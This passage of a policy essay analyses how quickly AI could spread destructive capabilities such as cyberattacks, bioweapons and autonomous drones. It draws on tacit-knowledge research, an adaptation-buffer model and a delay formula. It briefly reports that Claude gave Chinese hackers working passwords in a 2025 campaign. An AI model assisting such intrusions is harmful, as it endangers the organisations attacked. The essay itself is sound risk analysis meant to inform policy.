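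In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal, Dennis concludes, it seems rightly, that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a programme slower, more expensive and more likely to fail early on, but does not stop a determined state.

### The same problem in biology

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a political scientist at George Mason University, interviewed people who had worked in the American and Soviet biological weapons programmes. In *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea, she described a Soviet institute staffed by leading virologists. Even with experienced weapons scientists training them, the virologists needed about five years to learn weapons work. American veterans told her that it took them about two decades to feel they knew enough.

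Written instructions helped less than one might expect. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* describes a Soviet factory in Kazakhstan that took five years to produce a weapon designed elsewhere, despite receiving samples and extensive protocols. The designers had to work on site with the factory's staff, who then spent three more years adapting the process to local conditions.

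*Barriers to bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) argues that small programmes have the same difficulties and that secrecy makes them worse. A covert group separates its members so that one arrest or defection won't expose everyone, but people who can't talk to each other learn slowly. The same should hold for a secret hacking team, although hackers can practise without a laboratory that might attract attention.

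However, the American and Soviet programmes were meant to produce reliable weapons in quantity. A group that would settle for one crude attack might need much less skill, just as deploying wiper malware takes less skill than sabotaging a refinery. The programmes are therefore better evidence of how hard it is to build an arsenal than of how hard it is to carry out a single attack.

### Ding on general-purpose technologies

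A different argument for slow spread comes from economic history. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) compares AI with electricity. Both are general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, have many uses, and deliver their full benefits only when other technologies change around them. A factory that replaced its steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy. Most of the productivity gain came after factories rebuilt their whole system so that each machine had its own motor.

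Armed forces took many decades to electrify, and those with a strong electrical industry at home gained the most. The Russian military pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904. But Russia did not reach Britain's 1910 level of electricity generation per person until 1930, and its armed forces could not take full advantage of the technology. Ding and Dafoe expect AI to favour militaries with a strong civilian AI industry in the same way. They disagree with scholars who think commercial technologies spread quickly and narrow the gap between leaders and laggards.

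Their argument is convincing for military power as a whole but much less so for a single kind of attack, because a gang that wants to wipe a hospital's computers does not need to reorganise an army. Electricity also required power stations, whereas a government or gang can download an AI model and run it on computers it already has or can rent.

### A skill that anyone can copy

The best reply to this evidence is that AI allows skill to spread without skilled people. Physics Today's *Learning to Build the Bomb* quotes Spinardi and MacKenzie's definition of tacit knowledge: knowledge that nobody has put into words, and perhaps nobody can, so people cannot effectively store it or pass it on by impersonal means. Nobody can write down everything a trained AI model has learned about finding software flaws either, but anyone who has the file of its parameters can copy all of it exactly. Britain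 had the reports of the Los Alamos metallurgists, and would have saved years if it could have copied their skill as well.

Machines have taken over skilled laboratory work before. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA. Each laboratory at first relied on one technician with "golden hands", but laboratories now buy a machine to do the work. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-Enabled Biological Threats* suggests that AI could further erode the barrier of tacit knowledge as biotechnology becomes more automated and standardised.

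Some researchers think the barrier in biology is already failing. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for the research institute RAND, warn that safety assessments relying on tacit knowledge may create a false sense of security. One of their cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. The biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange told 80,000 Hours in an interview that an AI model had designed genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that some of these viruses worked better than natural ones.

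Both examples are weaker evidence than they appear. One man's success shows that a determined amateur can sometimes learn difficult chemistry, but not how many others tried and failed. The second example shows that AI can design viruses, but skilled scientists built and tested them, so it is little evidence of what a novice could do.

A trial found no benefit from giving novices AI models to help with laboratory work. According to *Bio hazards*, only four participants with models completed the core tasks, compared with five in a group that had only the internet. The models often gave plausible but wrong answers. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that someone who needs a model's advice cannot tell when it is bad. The numbers are too small to rule out a modest benefit, and newer models may make fewer mistakes, but the trial is better evidence about novices than a list of what models know.

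Her objection is much weaker for hacking, because an attacker finds out almost at once whether an exploit works. Claude gave the Chinese hackers of 2025 some passwords that did not work, but they lost only the time it took to try them. A failed step in a laboratory can waste weeks or months of work. AI will therefore probably replace human skill sooner in software than in biology, even if its advice is equally reliable in both.

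An attacker also needs things that copying a model doesn't provide, such as unwritten knowledge of a particular refinery or a cyber command's permission to practise.

### How much time AI could save

A rough formula shows why it matters which part of the work AI speeds up:

delay = time to get the tool + time to build an organisation + time to prepare for the target

Suppose, using invented figures, that a government needs half a year to get the tool, six years to build an organisation that can use it, and one year to prepare for a particular target. The total delay is 7.5 years. If the government can download the tool at once, the delay falls to seven years. If AI instead cuts the time to build the organisation to one year, the delay falls to 2.5 years.

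The sum is correct only if each stage begins when the previous one ends. But a government can recruit people while it looks for tools. If those two stages run at the same time, the delay is the longer of the two plus the time to prepare. If all three do, the delay is the longest of the three.

| Tool, organisation, target (years) | One after another | Tool and organisation together, then target | All at once |
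| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5, 6, 1 | 7.5 | 7 | 6 |
| 0, 6, 1 (instant access) | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| 0.5, 1, 1 (faster organisation) | 2.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 2.5, 6, 1 (access two years later) | 9.5 | 7 | 6 |
| 2.5, 1, 1 (both changes) | 4.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |

When the stages overlap and building an organisation takes six years, earlier or later access to the tool makes no difference, because the government still has to wait for its people to be ready. If AI shortens the organisational work to one year, delaying access to the tool by two years adds 1.5 years to the total. Who can get the AI therefore matters more as AI supplies more of the skill.

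Complete overlap is unlikely, because somebody has to study the target and new recruits cannot do that well. The middle column is probably closest to how a government would work. The formula also leaves out governments that never finish. A command barred from operating in peacetime could still be unable to attack after twenty years.

Real organisations vary far more than the example suggests, as Iran's two years and North Korea's thirteen show. AI could plausibly reduce the time needed to train operators and write tools, but it is much less clear that AI could shorten a dispute between an army and an intelligence service over who is in charge.

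Governments that already have a cyber unit have done some or all of the slow organisational work. If they lack only operators' skill and a new model supplies it, dozens of them could become capable within a year or two of each other. The number of cyber forces grew by only four or five a year, but each government had to found its own, whereas a new model becomes available to all of them on the same day. This possibility is the best reason not to extrapolate from the slow spread of cyber capability so far.

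In an interview with Hear This Idea, Max Smeets suggested watching for frequent use inside cyber commands of AI that can do the work of a mid-level software engineer. He would regard that as a qualitative change. Such AI could also write malware for an intelligence service or cyber command, he said, and with the right data and somewhere to test, operations could reach a scale that is impossible today. Models can now do much of that engineering, but there is little public evidence of how often cyber commands use them.

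### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, observes in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that the cost of training the best AI model keeps rising, but the cost of matching a given level of ability falls fast once one model has reached it. She calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During that time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare.

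Policy can target either the most capable models of the day or any model above a fixed level of ability. Governments can track the few companies able to train the most capable models, because the training takes huge numbers of chips. But a model that helps a novice attack a power grid is still dangerous after better models appear, and within a couple of years it may run on a good home computer. Toner compares this to a world in which a bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone who owned a large plot of land.

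She proposes using the buffer to help infrastructure companies improve their security, to build new defensive tools with the best models, and to plan how to recover from large attacks. Briefly delaying the release of powerful open models would lengthen the buffer, as would better forecasts of coming capabilities. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) likewise argues that controlling the spread of AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, so societies should also reduce the harm that a given level of spread would do.

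In hacking, defenders have little time before open-weight models catch up with closed ones. Open-weight models lag by about 180 to 210 days, and makers of industrial control systems take about 150 days to fix a flaw. If a new closed model found such a flaw on its first day, plants would have one or two months to install the fix before an open model could find the same flaw, and many would not install it in time.

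Toner's buffer ends when the tool becomes widely available, so it corresponds to the first term of the delay formula. Defenders have longer than her definition implies if attackers still need years to build an organisation, but little more than the buffer if the model supplies the skill. Toner accepts that even good use of the buffer may fail to prevent a catastrophe if AI advances very quickly, or if someone finds a way to make models already in circulation much better at hacking.

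### The case for limiting access

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes three kinds of control to keep dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists and small pariah states. Governments would track advanced AI chips much as they track uranium, partly by adding features that report a chip's location. Developers would guard the parameters of their strongest models like other sensitive information. AI companies would detect and block malicious users, much as DNA synthesis companies screen orders for known pathogens.

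The argument for restricting the spread of AI-enabled destructive means rests on the damage that one successful attack could do. If AI let a small group carry out attacks that only great powers can manage now, deterrence would be a poor safeguard, because some terrorists have no territory to retaliate against. North Korea's record also shows that sanctions do not stop every state. Keeping the capability from such groups and states would then justify a great deal of effort.

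Critics doubt the nuclear comparison holds. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy, continuing investment and even military confrontation, and was somewhat enforceable only because bombs depend on a physical material, enriched uranium. Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* adds that once a capable model runs on local hardware, nobody can monitor how its owner uses it. Toner thinks export controls on chips could reduce the number of companies or states able to train frontier models, but would not stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement.

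The history of cyber tools supports parts of both positions. The NSA kept EternalBlue secret for years before it leaked, so guarding model parameters could significantly delay their spread but may fail suddenly. A stolen model could stay useful longer than EternalBlue did, because Microsoft could patch the flaw that EternalBlue exploited, but no single patch would make a general hacking model harmless.

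Permanently restricting a fixed capability looks unrealistic for software attacks, and Hendrycks and colleagues give little reason to think otherwise given falling costs. A delay of a year or two is more achievable, but its value depends on what attackers lack. If they mainly lack skill that AI can supply, the delay protects people for most of that time, but it may achieve nothing if they mainly need a spy inside the target plant.

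### Software, laboratories and factories

AI should speed up the spread of software attacks more than that of other destructive means. Attackers can copy both the tool and much of the skill, test their work in seconds and rent the computers they need. For attacks on office networks in general, all three terms of the formula could become short. For sabotage of one industrial plant, preparation would probably become the longest stage.

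Weapons that need materials and laboratories involve at least one more delay, the time it takes to obtain the materials and make them usable. A nuclear programme needs uranium or plutonium, which an AI model cannot supply, and the facilities for making either are costly and hard to hide. AI might help with calculations, but powerful computers have been on sale for decades and Iraq still did not manage to build a bomb. Nuclear weapons will therefore probably keep spreading more slowly than cyber capability, even with excellent AI.

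Biology is harder to judge. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley points out that civilian laboratories use much of the same material and equipment as weapons programmes, which leaves knowledge as the main barrier. She finds this reassuring because the knowledge is so hard to acquire. But an AI system that did supply it would therefore remove more of the total barrier than it would for nuclear weapons. For now, the evidence favours her view, because experiments are slow and every process has to be adapted to its site. Automated laboratories that outsiders can hire could weaken her argument if AI ran the experiments and the owners did not check what their customers were making.

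Autonomous weapons have to be manufactured. A government can copy the software that steers a drone as easily as any other file, but it has to build or buy each drone. A workshop that makes 50 a day needs 200 days to make 10,000, however good the software is. Hendrycks and colleagues treat designing military drones as a well-defined technical problem, and securing supply chains and reorganising armed forces as much messier ones. Ding and Dafoe's argument also fits this case best, because a large drone force depends on factories, engineers, maintenance and units that know how to use it.

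A state that already owns thousands of remotely piloted drones might make many of them autonomous by adding new software and perhaps a small computer to each. Because the drones are already built, the change could take months instead of years. Terrorists could adapt a few commercial drones in the same way, but they would have trouble assembling thousands without anyone noticing.

### What could make the spread faster or slower than in cyber

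AI-enabled destructive means could spread faster than cyber capability did if companies sell them as a complete service, as spyware vendors do. Like those vendors, a company whose AI service attacks widely used software could divide its costs among many customers.

A public success could also speed up the spread. MacKenzie and Spinardi note that the British bomb encouraged France, and that the Chinese bomb showed poorer countries they did not have to be highly industrialised to build one. Stuxnet similarly showed that cyber sabotage could work. If a small group used AI to carry out a single devastating attack, others would see that the effort was worth making, even if nobody published the method.

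Slow, expensive testing would hold back the spread, as would a need for scarce materials or precise effects, because each keeps some of the work outside the model. Defenders could also use the best models to fix most of the flaws in common software before others can find them. An attacker with an older model might then achieve little with a tool that would have been devastating a year earlier. Fear of retaliation should restrain states more than it did in cyber, where most attacks have caused limited damage, but it would do less to restrain groups that expect to die or stay anonymous.

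### Holding a tool and being able to use it

As long as skill remains scarce, counting everyone who has a tool will overstate the number of serious attackers. But the ratio of seven repeat attackers to 61 cyber forces can't be used to estimate how many people with AI models will become attackers, because those forces all belonged to governments with a budget and some staff. Anyone with a suitable computer can have an open-weight model, so millions of people could have one, most of them harmless.

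A widely available model can be dangerous even if very few people are both willing and able to do great harm with it. If a million people download a capable model and one in 100,000 has both the wish and the other means needed to do such harm, those ten people would outnumber the seven states, though a person with a laptop is unlikely to match a state's patience or its access to a particular target.

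As models take over more of the skilled work, the number of dangerous users will depend less on skill and more on willingness to cause harm. The past rarity of devastating cyberattacks by small groups is a poor guide to that number and should not reassure governments, because for most of cyber history the people most willing to cause mass destruction were unable to do so. Governments would learn more from trials that give novices and moderately skilled teams the latest open models, have them attempt a complete operation on a defended test network, and record where they still get stuck.
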